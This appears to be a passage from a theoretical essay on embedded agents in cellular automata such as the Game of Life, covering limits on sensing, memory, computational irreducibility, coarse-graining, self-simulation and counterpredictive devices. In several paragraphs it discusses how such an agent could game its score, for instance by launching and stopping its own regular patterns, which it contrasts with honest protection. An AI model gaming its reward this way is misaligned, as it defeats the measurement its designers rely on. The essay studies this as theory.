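| II | Simple structures that stay fixed or repeat | 73.3% | 72.3% |
| III | Apparent randomness | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| IV | A mix of order and randomness, with moving structures | 54.5% | 54.7% |

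Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the agent learned very little about classes III and IV. Class II is more informative because its rules range from almost perfectly predictable to no better than chance. Under rule 232, each cell adopts the majority state among itself and its two neighbours. If a cell agrees with either neighbour, as it does in six of the eight combinations of the three cells' states, it never changes again. In the other two combinations, the best guess is right about 80% of the time, so overall accuracy is 95%.

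Rule 170 is even simpler, since each cell copies its right-hand neighbour. Yet the agent gets only 50%, because the state that arrives after 53 steps started 53 places to the right, which is the same as 13 places on this ring. An agent that had seen that one cell could predict perfectly. Rule 170 is hard because of where that cell is, and the pattern's orderly look doesn't show this.

High accuracy doesn't always show foresight either. Under rule 2, only about one cell in eight is a 1 in the long run, so an agent that always predicts 0 is right about 87.5% of the time without looking at anything.

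Voting didn't help on average, and under rule 232 it reduced accuracy. A group of three was right 91% of the time, because the two neighbouring agents were right only about 76% of the time and their errors were not independent of the central agent's. But the agents pooled only their guesses, not their observations, which together covered five cells. A single forecaster that saw all five would be uncertain only when their states alternate, as in 10101, and would be right about 98.75% of the time on a long row. An agent with several sensors should therefore combine the raw readings before forecasting.

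### Receiving an influence and knowing its source

On a ring of 20 cells, every cell can influence every other within ten steps, so the whole world would eventually influence an agent that kept watching. The agent might still not know the world's state, because different states can have the same effect on its sensors. *Output Selection and Observer Design for Boolean Control Networks* (2018) calls a network of two-state variables observable if a long enough record of its inputs and outputs always identifies the starting state, and reconstructable if such a record always identifies the final state. An observable network is also reconstructable, because the starting state and the inputs determine the final state.

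Different grids in the Game of Life can lead to the same next grid, so an agent may know the present state without ever learning the past one. This reduces what it has to find out before it can make a forecast.

In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) ask what observers can learn if they are physical systems in a deterministic world. This world consists of classical particles with positions and momenta. A measurement is an interaction between an object and an apparatus that leaves a record in the observer. The observer knows the laws but has no prior information about the object.

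What the record then reveals about the object's present state depends on how much the observer knows about the starting state of the apparatus:

- If the apparatus could have started in any state, the record reveals nothing. In this world, the laws can turn some starting state into any combination of object and record, so every record is compatible with every state of the object.
- If the apparatus started in one particular state that the observer knows, the observer can learn the object's exact state.
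- If the observer has partial information about the apparatus, it can often learn at most half of the object's variables, such as its position or its momentum but not both.

*Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves, 2024) had already derived the limit of one half for observers whose records reflect only half of their own variables. The 2026 paper shows that the limit remains even for observers with full access to their own state if the measurement has to be repeatable, meaning that a second measurement straight afterwards would give the same result.

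These theorems don't apply directly to Life, where some grids have no possible predecessor and a random start tends to lose its variety, but they show why the designer's contribution matters so much. When the designer chooses a sensor's starting state, the agent has the knowledge it needs to interpret a signal. It loses that knowledge if a stray glider scrambles the sensor.

Gonda and colleagues also find that it is generally easier to learn about the past than about the future. In one of their interactions, the object and the apparatus swap states. The observer gets a perfect record of the object's earlier state, but the object is no longer in that state. Similarly, a sensor in Life that detects a glider by colliding with it destroys the glider whose path it has just established. The sentinel in the warning example must therefore let the glider through or replace it. If it destroys the glider,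 the signal is useful only as evidence of a gun that will send more gliders.

### Why a part cannot hold the whole

Even if information reached the agent instantly, the agent would have to store it. Suppose the grid has *N* cells and the agent occupies *n* of them. The agent then has 2ⁿ possible states, and the remaining cells have 2ᴺ⁻ⁿ. On a grid of 200 by 200, an agent of 10,000 cells has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states and its surroundings have 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰, so no encoding can give each state of the surroundings its own internal state. The finite capacity that Lewandowski and colleagues prove for embedded automata comes from the same shortage of states.

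Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved more generally that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. The theorem covers classical and quantum systems, whether their laws are deterministic or involve chance. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) restates the reasoning. If two states of the whole system leave the observer in the same state, the observer can't tell them apart, and at least one such pair always exists. In classical systems, such a pair exists because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole.

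The same shortage affects an agent's knowledge of itself. An agent's record of its own state occupies only some of its cells, which have fewer possible states than the whole agent. Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, reaches a similar conclusion without counting states. Suppose an observer can always judge some property of itself correctly. Whether it judges correctly is then another property of the observer, and to observe that property perfectly, it would need to be able to report either answer truthfully. But a correct report that it observes imperfectly would be an example of perfect observation. Aerts concludes from this contradiction, which resembles the liar paradox, that no observer can perfectly observe its own state, but accepts that real observers can still get many properties right with high probability.

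None of this by itself stops the agent from gaming its score. Breuer's theorem guarantees that the agent will confuse some pair of states, but the difference between them may not affect the score. For example, two grids might differ only in a distant block that nothing ever hits. To cheat, the agent only has to tell apart states that require different actions. If it wants to send a glider through a gap in a stream that repeats every 30 steps, it needs to know which step the stream is on, and five bits are enough to store that.

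### Worlds with short descriptions

The counting argument applies to a grid that could be in any state. Some worlds have much shorter descriptions, and an agent may be able to store one of these in full. For example, recording a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells with one bit per cell takes a million bits. If the grid contains only 50 gliders, a list of them needs about 20 bits for each glider's position and 4 more for its direction of travel and its stage in the four-step cycle. The list takes about 1,200 bits, which an agent of 10,000 cells has room for.

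A complete description of the world must also cover the agent. If the agent consists largely of repeated parts, such as rows of identical memory units, a short text can describe its construction. The description must also cover the memory that holds this text, but it doesn't have to contain a literal copy of itself, because the recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, shows that a program can obtain its own full code. Someone who wants a toy model of embedded agency can therefore choose a world compressible enough for the agent to represent all of it.

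Such worlds are extremely rare among all possible grids. A memory of 10,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, so it can describe at most one in 2⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the grids with a million cells. A random starting grid will almost certainly not be one it can describe. But designers rarely start from random grids, and busy patterns often settle into simple debris, as the R-pentomino does.

A list of objects can also grow quickly once the objects collide, because the debris may take many more entries to describe than the gliders that produced it. On a closed grid, the agent can avoid this by keeping the original list and a count of the steps since then. Together with the rule, these determine every later state, and the count adds only about 20 bits for the first million steps. This saves memory but takes time, because the agent has to work forward from the original list to find the grid's state at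 a later step.

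## Can the agent compute the future before it happens?

Suppose an agent knows everything it needs at step 0 and wants to forecast an event at step *T*. If the calculation takes *C* steps, the lead time, meaning the number of steps between the finished forecast and the event, is

lead time = *T* − *C*

The agent can use the forecast only if the lead time is long enough for its signals or gliders to reach their destination. If the lead time is negative, the event happens before the agent finishes predicting it.

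The most direct method is to apply the rule repeatedly. To find the state of one Life cell at step 100, the agent must first work out 9 cells at step 99, 25 at step 98 and so on, back to 39,601 cells at step 1. That makes 1,333,300 updates in total, so an agent that updated one cell per step would finish more than a million steps late.

Updating many cells at once saves time. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* compares serial and parallel prediction on a grid with *d* dimensions. To predict *t* steps, a serial computer, which does one operation at a time, needs a number of operations that grows as *t*^(*d*+1), while a parallel computer with enough processors needs time that grows only as *t*. But a parallel agent would still have to finish 100 rounds of updates before step 100 to predict it in advance, and no circuit made of cells can complete a round in less than one step. The agent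 therefore needs a shortcut that skips some of the steps in between.

### Wolfram's claim that some processes have no shortcut

Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, argued that many processes have no shortcut for predicting their outcome. He called a process computationally irreducible if the only general way to find its outcome is to simulate it or watch it happen. In an automaton that produces a simple repeating pattern, a predictor can find a cell's state at step *t* in about the time it takes to read the digits of *t*, which is seven digits for step one million. In an irreducible automaton, the predictor has to work through about a million steps.

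Wolfram reasoned that a shortcut for predicting a process requires a more sophisticated computation than the process itself. A universal automaton, such as Life, can perform any computation, so no predictor can be more sophisticated than it. He treated the existence of universal automata as known, but he only expected most random-looking automata to be irreducible. He proposed as a thesis that irreducibility is common in physics. He also allowed that some questions about irreducible systems are easier to answer.

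The argument has a gap. Universality, the ability to run any program, doesn't guarantee that the near future is hard to predict, because a universal automaton may run programs slowly. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) describes automata that take *n*ᵏ steps to simulate *n* steps of a Turing machine, for any chosen *k*. If *k* is 2, the automaton takes a million steps to simulate a thousand. A predictor that recognises which machine the cells encode could run that machine directly and finish far sooner. *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* (2021) gives examples of automata that can run any program but, under a standard conjecture, cannot do so efficiently.

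The definition of computational irreducibility also needs refining. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out that a predictor might follow a slightly altered version of a process's steps, which shouldn't count as a shortcut. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) gave a formal definition that allows for such variations. They proved that if a process meets this definition, no computation can reach its *n*th state faster than simulation does. Applying this theorem to Life would first require a proof that Life meets the definition.

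A predictor with faster hardware can still predict an irreducible process. As *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) notes, a faster computer can go through all the same steps sooner. This helps a person running Life on a laptop but not the agent, because the agent's circuits advance on the same clock as the events it wants to predict.

### What the proofs establish

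No program can decide, for every starting pattern in a universal automaton, whether the pattern will ever die out if there is no deadline. Mathematicians call such questions undecidable. One can build a pattern that dies out if and only if a given program halts, and Alan Turing proved that no program can tell in every case whether another program will halt.

Undecidability matters if the agent scores only when a heart survives for ever, but not if scoring stops at step 1,000, because running the grid for 1,000 steps gives the answer. On a closed grid, even the ultimate fate is decidable, since the grid must eventually repeat an earlier state. But that can take extremely long, and Wolfram explains that presumably no method is fast in general for universal automata.

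P-completeness deals with questions that do have a deadline. The class P contains the problems a serial computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Predicting a cell from the starting cells in its past light cone is in P, because direct simulation is fast enough. Some problems in P can be solved much faster with many processors. One worker needs about a million additions to add up a million numbers, but half a million workers who add them in pairs can finish in 20 rounds. The class NC contains the problems that allow speedups on this scale.

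A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. A very fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in P. Complexity theorists generally believe that no such method exists, which is the conjecture that NC and P are different.

A common way to prove that prediction is P-complete is to build a logic circuit into the starting state, so that predicting the right cell also gives the circuit's output. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* does this for two rules under which cells vote with their neighbours. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that prediction is P-complete for Rule 110, an elementary automaton in which a 0 copies its right-hand neighbour and a 1 stays 1 unless both its neighbours are also 1. They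 showed that Rule 110 can simulate a Turing machine in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the machine's running time.

If NC and P differ, as conjectured, the P-completeness of predicting Rule 110 rules out only enormous parallel savings. It also concerns the hardest starting states, not the ones an agent is likely to meet. A method that needed a tenth as many rounds as direct simulation, or only the square root of *t* rounds, would be compatible with it. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) therefore overstates such results when it takes them to mean that a predictor must simulate every step in sequence, "without shortcuts".

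*Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* derives a stronger limit for two automata that model fluids as colliding particles. Under a stricter conjecture, the parallel time needed to predict step *t* must grow at least as fast as the square root of *t*. That limit would still allow an agent to predict step one million in about a thousand parallel rounds.

The difficulty of prediction also depends on the rule. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) studies freezing automata, whose cells can change in only one direction, such as from 0 to 1. Predicting any one-dimensional freezing automaton is in NL, a class of problems that can all be solved very quickly in parallel. But predicting a two-dimensional extension of one of these rules is P-complete.

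The time hierarchy theorem, another standard result, rules out some shortcuts without relying on any conjecture. It implies that the results of some computations of *t* steps can't be predicted in time that grows only with the number of digits in *t*. Life can run such computations with a modest slowdown, so no method that fast can predict Life from every starting state. However, the agent only needs to predict the events that affect its score.

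### Shortcuts for regular patterns

A glider's position in empty space follows a simple formula. After *t* steps, where *t* is a multiple of 4, the glider has moved *t*/4 cells horizontally and *t*/4 cells vertically. A circuit that divides by four and adds can predict the glider's position at step 4,000 without simulating the earlier steps.

Some automata that look random have formulas too. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Over two steps, the cell's own starting state enters the calculation twice and cancels out, so the result depends only on the cells two places away on either side. The same cancellation happens each time the number of steps doubles, so after 1,024 steps the cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places away started as 1.

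So two lookups replace 1,024 rounds of updates. But a signal from either cell takes at least 1,024 steps to arrive, so the agent can use the formula to predict early only if it already knows both cells' starting states.

Hashlife, an algorithm that Bill Gosper developed in the early 1980s, saves work by reusing results. It divides the grid into squares whose sides are powers of two. An 8 by 8 square determines its central 4 by 4 cells two steps later, because cells outside the square cannot affect them in that time. Hashlife computes this result once and stores it. When the same square turns up again, anywhere on the grid and at any step, it looks up the result. It combines these results to get those for larger squares. Each time the side doubles, a stored result covers twice as many steps, so one lookup for a 1,024 by 1,024 square skips 256 steps.

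Hashlife works very well on large, regular machines. The reference page *OTCA metapixel* describes a blinker simulated in Life, which is itself simulated in Life. One cycle takes 2,496,135,168 steps, and each simulated cell at the top level is about 4.2 million real cells wide. An ordinary computer using Hashlife can run the cycle in about a day. But on a disordered grid, few large squares recur, so the table uses up memory and saves little work.

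An agent could use the same idea on a small scale by storing the outcomes of patterns it often meets. For example, an agent that had stored the R-pentomino's final debris could forecast it 1,103 steps ahead, as soon as it recognised the pattern. The forecast would hold only if nothing else collided with the pattern in the meantime. The designer would also have done much of the predicting, by working out the result outside the grid and writing it into the agent's memory.

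These shortcuts suit an agent that wants to cheat. If it launches its own objects and then stops them, it can choose regular objects, a steady gun and an empty path, and so calculate the outcome with arithmetic. An agent that provides honest protection may have to predict collisions between objects it didn't choose.

### When the score depends on a coarse feature

A score may not depend on the exact state of every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, looked for automata whose large-scale behaviour follows a rule of its own. They grouped the cells of a row into blocks of *N* and used a function *P* to turn each block into a single coarse cell, throwing away some of the detail. They then looked for a new rule *g* that gives the same answer whether the detail goes before or after the run:

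*P*(the row after *N* steps of the old rule) = one step of *g* on *P*(the row now)

This had to hold exactly for every starting row. If it does, a predictor who needs only the coarse cells can discard the detail at the start and run the smaller automaton.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found such a description for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents under swapping left with right or 0 with 1. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that larger blocks would work for these rules too, but they lacked the computing power to search further. The coarse version can be as complicated as the original, so finding one doesn't always make a rule easy to predict.

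Rule 146 shows how much a coarse description can simplify a system's behaviour. A cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. The resulting patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as 1 only if all three cells were 1. The blocks then follow Rule 128, so a block becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbouring blocks are 1.

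Under Rule 146, three adjacent 1s can come only from five adjacent 1s one step earlier. Three adjacent 1s at step 300 therefore require 603 adjacent 1s at the start. In a random starting row, the chance of that at any given place is less than one in 10¹⁸¹. An agent that earned points for the absence of three adjacent 1s at step 300 could forecast its score almost perfectly without knowing what the individual cells would do.

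Rule 184, a simple model of traffic, has a more informative coarse version. Each 1 is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Grouping the cells in pairs gives a three-state automaton that tracks empty road, moving traffic and jams, but not each car's position.

The gains were much smaller for Rule 110. Israeli and Goldenfeld could reduce the 64 possible blocks of six cells only to 63, and they could remove 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks of 12. The only simple forecast they found was that certain sequences of cells can't appear after the first few steps. They had more success with a 14-state universal automaton by Albert and Culik, whose design leaves part of the rule open. With a suitable choice for that part, its coarse version has four states and never changes. The coarse version includes some lasting structures and leaves out the complicated activity around them, so even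 an automaton that can run any program may have features that are easy to predict.

*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) draws the broader conclusion that irreducibility comes from a failure to find the right variables. It compares coarse-graining to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without following its molecules. This helps the agent less than it helps a physicist, who can choose which variables to study, because the agent's designer has already chosen the score. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that an automaton allows only certain coarse descriptions. If the score depends on details that all of these discard, coarse-graining won't predict it.

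In Life, a score for keeping some live cells in a large area might be easy to forecast even if a score for the state of one cell at step 1,000 is not. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested only one-dimensional automata, so their count doesn't show how often this happens in Life. A designer can also deliberately make a score depend on hard-to-predict details, for example by using a pseudo-random generator to choose when to measure.

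### Running Life inside Life

If the agent has no shortcut, it can run a model of the grid. It could build one from Brice Due's OTCA metapixels, which are blocks of cells that take 35,328 steps to simulate one step. Each block is 2,048 cells wide, excluding the edges that overlap with neighbouring blocks, according to *OTCA metapixel* and *Life Universe* (2023), which explains an animation built from these blocks.

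Counting neighbours takes much of the time. Ghassaei describes a train of nine spaceships that travels around the tile and loses one ship at each live neighbour. The number of ships left shows how many neighbours are alive, and further collisions compare that number with Life's rule. The distance around a tile is about 8,200 cells, so at half a cell per step the train alone takes roughly 16,000 steps.

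Suppose the agent uses these tiles to forecast one cell 100 steps ahead. It needs a model of 201 by 201 cells, which takes up a square of 411,648 by 411,648 real cells, about 169 billion in all. Even if the model starts at step 0 with all the right information, it needs

100 × 35,328 = 3,532,800 steps

The event happens at step 100, so the forecast arrives 3,532,700 steps late. Forecasting further ahead lengthens the delay, because the model falls another 35,327 steps behind with every step it simulates.

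Other designs run at different speeds but would also finish the forecast too late. The P5760 unit Life cell, which Ghassaei mentions, takes 5,760 steps to simulate one step, so its forecast would be 575,900 steps late. The *p1 megacell*, which can simulate a wider range of rules, takes 16,777,216 steps for each simulated step and would need about 1.7 billion steps for the same forecast.

The agent could instead set up an exact copy of the region elsewhere on the grid. The copy would reach step 100 at the same moment as the original, and the agent would still have to read the result. A formula scales much better. The table compares these methods, assuming for illustration that a circuit can evaluate a formula in 100 steps per binary digit of *T*.

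| Method | Steps needed | Lead time for *T* = 100 | Lead time for *T* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTCA metapixels | 35,328 × *T* | −3,532,700 | −35,327,000,000 |
| Exact copy of the region | *T* | 0 | 0 |
| Formula | 100 × binary digits of *T* | −600 | 998,000 |

The formula is too slow for an event 100 steps away but gives ample warning of a distant one. Coarse-graining falls between simulation and a formula. If one step of the coarse rule covers *N* steps of the world, and the agent needs *s* steps to simulate it, then

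lead time = *T* × (1 − *s*/*N*)

The lead time is positive only if *N* is larger than *s*. With a simulator as slow as the metapixel, each coarse step would have to cover more than 35,328 steps of the world. The agent would do better to look for a coarse rule with a formula, such as Rule 128.

### Simulating a world that contains the simulator

So far, the model has covered a region that doesn't include the agent. A complete forecast would also have to include the computer making it. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, proved that this task isn't endless, even though the computer would have to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on.

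Wolpert divides a universe into a computer and its environment. His proof makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many possible states, and the computer can extend its memory by any finite amount as it runs.
- A computable function *g* gives the complete state of the universe at any time Δ*t*, given the starting state *w* of the environment and the starting program *n* of the computer.
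- The computer can run any program.
- The computer starts with only its program and reads the data it needs from the environment.

Life has a computable rule and can contain universal computers, so it comes close to meeting the second and third assumptions. The last assumption is much harder to meet because the computer has to obtain the complete starting state of its surroundings, and an ordinary agent in Life sees only what its sensors can reach.

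To deal with the apparent regress, Wolpert uses the second recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved. Let *Q*(*x*, *e*) be any computable procedure that takes some data *x* and the code *e* of a program. According to the theorem, some program *e* gives the output *Q*(*x*, *e*) for every *x*, which means that it runs *Q* on its own code. The proof constructs this program as follows:

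1. Define an operation *S* on programs that take two inputs. Given such a program *t*, *S* produces a new program with one input, which runs *t* with *t*'s own code as the first input. So *S*(*t*), given *x*, computes *t*(*t*, *x*). *S* only has to rewrite code, so it always finishes.
2. Write a program *k* that takes the inputs *t* and *x* and computes *Q*(*x*, *S*(*t*)).
3. Apply *S* to *k* and call the result *e*, so that *e* = *S*(*k*).

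Running *e* on any data *x* then gives

*e*(*x*) = *k*(*k*, *x*) = *Q*(*x*, *S*(*k*)) = *Q*(*x*, *e*)

The program *e* stores *k* and rebuilds its own full code by applying *S* to it.

Wolpert takes *Q* to be the function that predicts the universe, with the time Δ*t* fixed. The theorem then supplies a program *n*\* for which

*n*\*(*w*) = *g*(Δ*t*, *w*, *n*\*)

When the computer runs *n*\*, it eventually stops and outputs the complete state of the universe at time Δ*t*, including its own state. Wolpert calls this the self-simulation lemma. It holds for every starting state of the environment, but a different Δ*t* generally requires a different program.

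The lemma guarantees that the computer finishes, but Wolpert proves that it always finishes after Δ*t*. Suppose it finished at or before Δ*t*. By his definition, the computer would then stop and keep the answer in its memory, so the answer would still be there at Δ*t*. But the answer describes both the environment and the computer's entire memory at Δ*t*. If the environment has more than one possible state, this description is too long to fit in that memory, which is a contradiction.

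Compression doesn't solve this problem. The computer could store a short program that generates the endlessly nested description, but the program would never finish running.

How late the answer arrives is an open question. Wolpert asks how small the ratio of computing time to Δ*t* can be and how it depends on the size of the environment, but he doesn't calculate it. The computation for a later moment may even finish sooner than the one for an earlier moment, as long as each finishes after the moment it describes.

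A computer can satisfy the definition without predicting anything, because the answer is always late. In one of Wolpert's examples, the computer stays blank until Δ*t* and then copies down the state of its environment. He rules this out by requiring the computer to stop interacting with the environment well before Δ*t*. Even then, it can count the steps until Δ*t* and afterwards calculate the environment's state at Δ*t*. In another version, the computer works continuously through a series of moments but finishes describing each one only when the next has arrived.

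Wolpert's results therefore rule out an early forecast of the whole world, including the forecasting computer, but still allow an early forecast of part of it. The contradiction arises only because a complete forecast has to contain the computer's whole memory, and a forecast of one glider's position or one bit of a register can be much shorter. Whether a partial forecast arrives in time depends on the shortcuts available, although Wolpert's separate work on "inference devices" shows that a predictor cannot correctly answer some partial questions, however fast it is.

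## Questions about the future that an agent inside the world must get wrong

Suppose the agent knows the state of every cell and can finish any calculation instantly. No pattern in Life could have these advantages, but assuming them removes the obstacles covered so far. The agent must still get some questions wrong, and we can show why with a single logic gate.

In the "not" gate from the opening section, a gun fires an unbroken stream of ships across an incoming stream, and a ship from the gun gets through only where the incoming stream has a gap. Suppose the agent must forecast at step 900 whether a ship will leave the gate at step 1,000, and it answers through the incoming stream by sending a ship for "yes" or leaving a gap for "no". If it sends a ship, it and the gun's ship destroy each other, so nothing leaves the gate. If it leaves a gap, the gun's ship gets through. The agent is wrong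 either way, although a person running the grid on a laptop could easily see what will happen.

The gate is a counterpredictive device, a mechanism that reads a prediction of its own behaviour and does the opposite. Philosophers call the resulting puzzle the paradox of predictability.

### From Popper to the two conditions

The puzzle began as an argument about physics and human choice, which Rummens and Cuypers trace to Karl Popper. He argued in 1950 that a physical predictor cannot fully predict its own future. One of his arguments used Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some questions undecided. Popper suggested that a computer could not foresee whether it would later manage to answer such a question about itself. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better predictor could respond to mathematical questions with an error message, which it could easily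 foresee.

From 1960, Donald MacKay examined what happens when people learn of a prediction about themselves. Takács describes MacKay's thought experiment in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, in which the brain works as mechanically as a clock and a computer predicts its behaviour from facts gathered without disturbing it. If the person hears the prediction, their brain changes, and the facts behind the prediction are out of date. MacKay concluded that a choice is "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it. Rummens and Cuypers reject this conclusion because it relies on an odd notion of truth, under which a prediction is true only if it holds whether or not the person hears and believes it.

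In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), Scriven imagined a person determined to defy a predictor. This person never hears the prediction, but has the same information and calculating ability as the predictor, and so can work it out and do the opposite. Scriven concluded that the information either implies a false prediction or implies none. Rummens and Cuypers think this is a mistake, because in a deterministic world complete information does imply what the person will do, and someone outside the world could derive it. A predictor inside the world fails because its prediction is itself an event in that world and has effects there.

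Their own version needs only a few symbols. At one time, a predictor must print a prediction *P*, either 0 or 1, of the action *A* that a device will take at a later time. The prediction succeeds if

*P* = *A*

Now add two conditions: the device receives *P*, and it always does the opposite of what it receives, so *A* = not-*P*. To succeed, the predictor would need

*P* = not-*P*

which has no solution.

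The outcome is still fully determined. Suppose the predictor prints 0 whenever it cannot find a solution. The device then outputs 1, and the predictor can work this out. But it cannot print the correct answer, because if it printed 1, the device would output 0.

Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference between external and embedded predictors by counting equations. The starting state *U*₀ fixes both the printed prediction *P* and the action *A*, so *P* = *g*(*U*₀) and *A* = *h*(*U*₀) for some functions *g* and *h*. An external predictor's prediction *P*\* is not an event in the world and only has to equal *A*. That gives three equations in three unknowns, and they always have a solution. An embedded predictor must satisfy *P* = *A*, which is a third equation in only two unknowns. The first two equations already fix *P* and *A*, and nothing guarantees that they match.

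Scriven's defiant person could not outwit an external predictor either. Someone inside the world could find out *P*\* only by working out the action *A* itself. Doing the opposite would then require *A* = not-*A*, which is impossible.

### Does the faster calculator win?

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), and several later writers connected the problem to the speed of calculation. Lewis and Richardson note that Scriven meant the result to hold however much the predictor knew about the data and the laws, but that knowledge doesn't settle who finishes calculating first. Suppose the predictor plans to announce 0 and secretly works out that the device will then choose 1. If the predictor switches its announcement to 1, the device can switch to 0, and so on. On this view, whichever side calculates faster will be one move ahead when time runs out.

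Rummens and Cuypers distinguish three cases, depending on how fast the predictor and the device are. If every move takes some time, a fast predictor may predict a slow device correctly, but someone could always build a faster device, so no predictor succeeds against all of them. If both are infinitely fast, the answer alternates between 0 and 1 without end. If only the predictor is infinitely fast, it succeeds, but only by waiting until the device has no time left to react. Against a very fast device, it must therefore announce its prediction so soon before the event that it hardly counts as a prediction.

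They therefore require the predictor to commit to its prediction at a fixed time before the action. As long as this leaves the device enough time to respond, the predictor's speed makes no difference.

On a Life grid, we can calculate exactly how much lead time the gate needs. Suppose the gate is 20 cells from the agent along a row, the announcement travels at half a cell per step, and the gate needs 30 steps to respond. The gate can then make any forecast false if the agent announces it at least 70 steps ahead. It cannot do this with a lead time under 20 steps, because influence travels at most one cell per step and so cannot reach the gate before the event. The agent cannot use such a late forecast to change what happens at the gate, but it may still be able to use it closer by, for example to change a register three cells away.

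### Wolpert's inference devices

A counterpredictive device has to receive the forecast or work it out. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved a more general result that needs no such device. It starts with the set *U* of all histories that the laws allow, where each history *u* covers the whole world at all times. An inference device consists of two functions:

- *X*(*u*), the setup function, gives the way the device is configured in history *u*, including the question it has to answer.
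- *Y*(*u*), the conclusion function, gives the device's answer, which is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Each answer must occur in at least one history.

Let Γ(*u*) be the quantity that the device is supposed to predict, such as the number of gliders in some region at step 1,000. Wolpert turns it into a list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the number 7?", and calls each of these a probe. The device *weakly infers* Γ if, for every probe *f*, there is some setup *x* that guarantees the right answer. So in every history with *X*(*u*) = *x*,

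*Y*(*u*) = *f*(Γ(*u*))

Under this definition, the device may use any method, have unlimited computing power and even answer after the event. The definition therefore covers observation and memory as well as prediction.

Wolpert proves that every device still has a yes-or-no quantity that it cannot infer. The proof is short if that quantity is the device's own answer, so that Γ = *Y*. There are then two questions to answer. "Will the answer be yes?" is easy, because the device is right whatever it says. But to get "Will the answer be no?" right, the device would need

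*Y* = −*Y*

which is impossible because *Y* is either 1 or −1. Wolpert compares this result to Turing's halting theorem.

Wolpert also gives an example about the later state of the world, in case the argument so far looks like a trick with words. Suppose a computer displays its answer at time *t* to a question about a later time *t*′. Let *G* be the set of all states of the world at time *t* in which the display shows "yes". Applying the laws to each state in *G* gives the set *H* of states that can follow at time *t*′. The question is "Will the state at time *t*′ lie outside *H*?"

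If the computer answers "yes", the world is in *G* at time *t*, so it will be in *H* at time *t*′, and that answer is wrong. If it answers "no", the world is outside *G*. As long as the laws never lead two different states to the same later state, the world will also be outside *H*, so "no" is wrong too. More time or information would not help. Wolpert points out that the computer fails even if its program explicitly contains the correct answer.

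In Life, different grids can lead to the same later grid, so the example works only if the answer leaves a trace that lasts until *t*′, for example in a memory circuit. An agent that acts on its forecasts will often leave such a trace. Without one, "no" can be the right answer. Suppose the display is a single cell, live for "yes" and dead for "no", with two layers of dead cells around it. One step later, that cell is dead in both cases and has affected nothing else. The grid that follows a "no" is therefore the same as the one that would have followed a "yes". It lies in *H*, and "no" is the right answer. The general theorem doesn't require a trace, because it concerns the answer itself.

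Wolpert also considers two devices that try to infer each other's answers. The devices are *distinguishable* if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Two distinguishable devices cannot each infer the other. If the first can infer the second, it has a setup that guarantees *Y*₁ = *Y*₂. If the second can infer the first, it can correctly answer "Is the first device's answer no?", so it has a setup that guarantees *Y*₂ = −*Y*₁. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups, and in that history the two answers would have to be both equal and opposite.

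Wolpert illustrates this with a rectangular grid that has one purple and one yellow particle at each position, each pointing up or down. The purple device's setup picks a row, and its answer is the direction of a purple particle in that row. The yellow device's setup picks a column, and its answer is the direction of a yellow particle in that column. To infer the yellow device, the purple one needs a row where the two particles at each position point the same way and another where they point opposite ways. To infer the purple device, the yellow one needs one column of each kind. The two devices cannot both infer each other, because the row of matching pairs would cross the column of opposite pairs, and the pair at that position cannot be both matching and opposite.

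If two agents on a grid can be set up independently, at most one can reliably predict the other's answers. Mutual prediction is sometimes possible when the setup of one agent restricts the setup of the other.

### Worlds that score an agent badly whatever it foresees

These limits affect any score that rewards accurate forecasts. If a test of 100 questions includes one about a gate that does the opposite of what the agent predicts, the agent can get at most 99 right. Another agent whose answers don't reach the gate could get all 100. That difference would come from how the test is wired, so it wouldn't measure how well either agent forecasts.

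In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring describe a more extreme case, a world that always gives one particular agent a score of 0 and every other agent a score of 1. That agent might foresee all of this and still be unable to change its score, because the score depends on which agent it is and not on what it does. A pattern that differed from it by a single irrelevant cell would score 1. Such a world exists for every agent, so no agent can be the best in all of them.

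The actual score is meaningless in this world because it can be higher or lower than the deserved score for reasons unrelated to foresight. If the designer wanted to measure protection, an excellent defender could deserve 1 and get 0, while an idle pattern could deserve 0 and get 1.

A world can also respond to a prediction of what the agent will do. Suppose the agent opens a left or right gate each round. A circuit elsewhere on the grid predicts the choice, and the agent gets a point only if the prediction is wrong. If the circuit has the agent's program and inputs and can run the program in time, the agent never scores.

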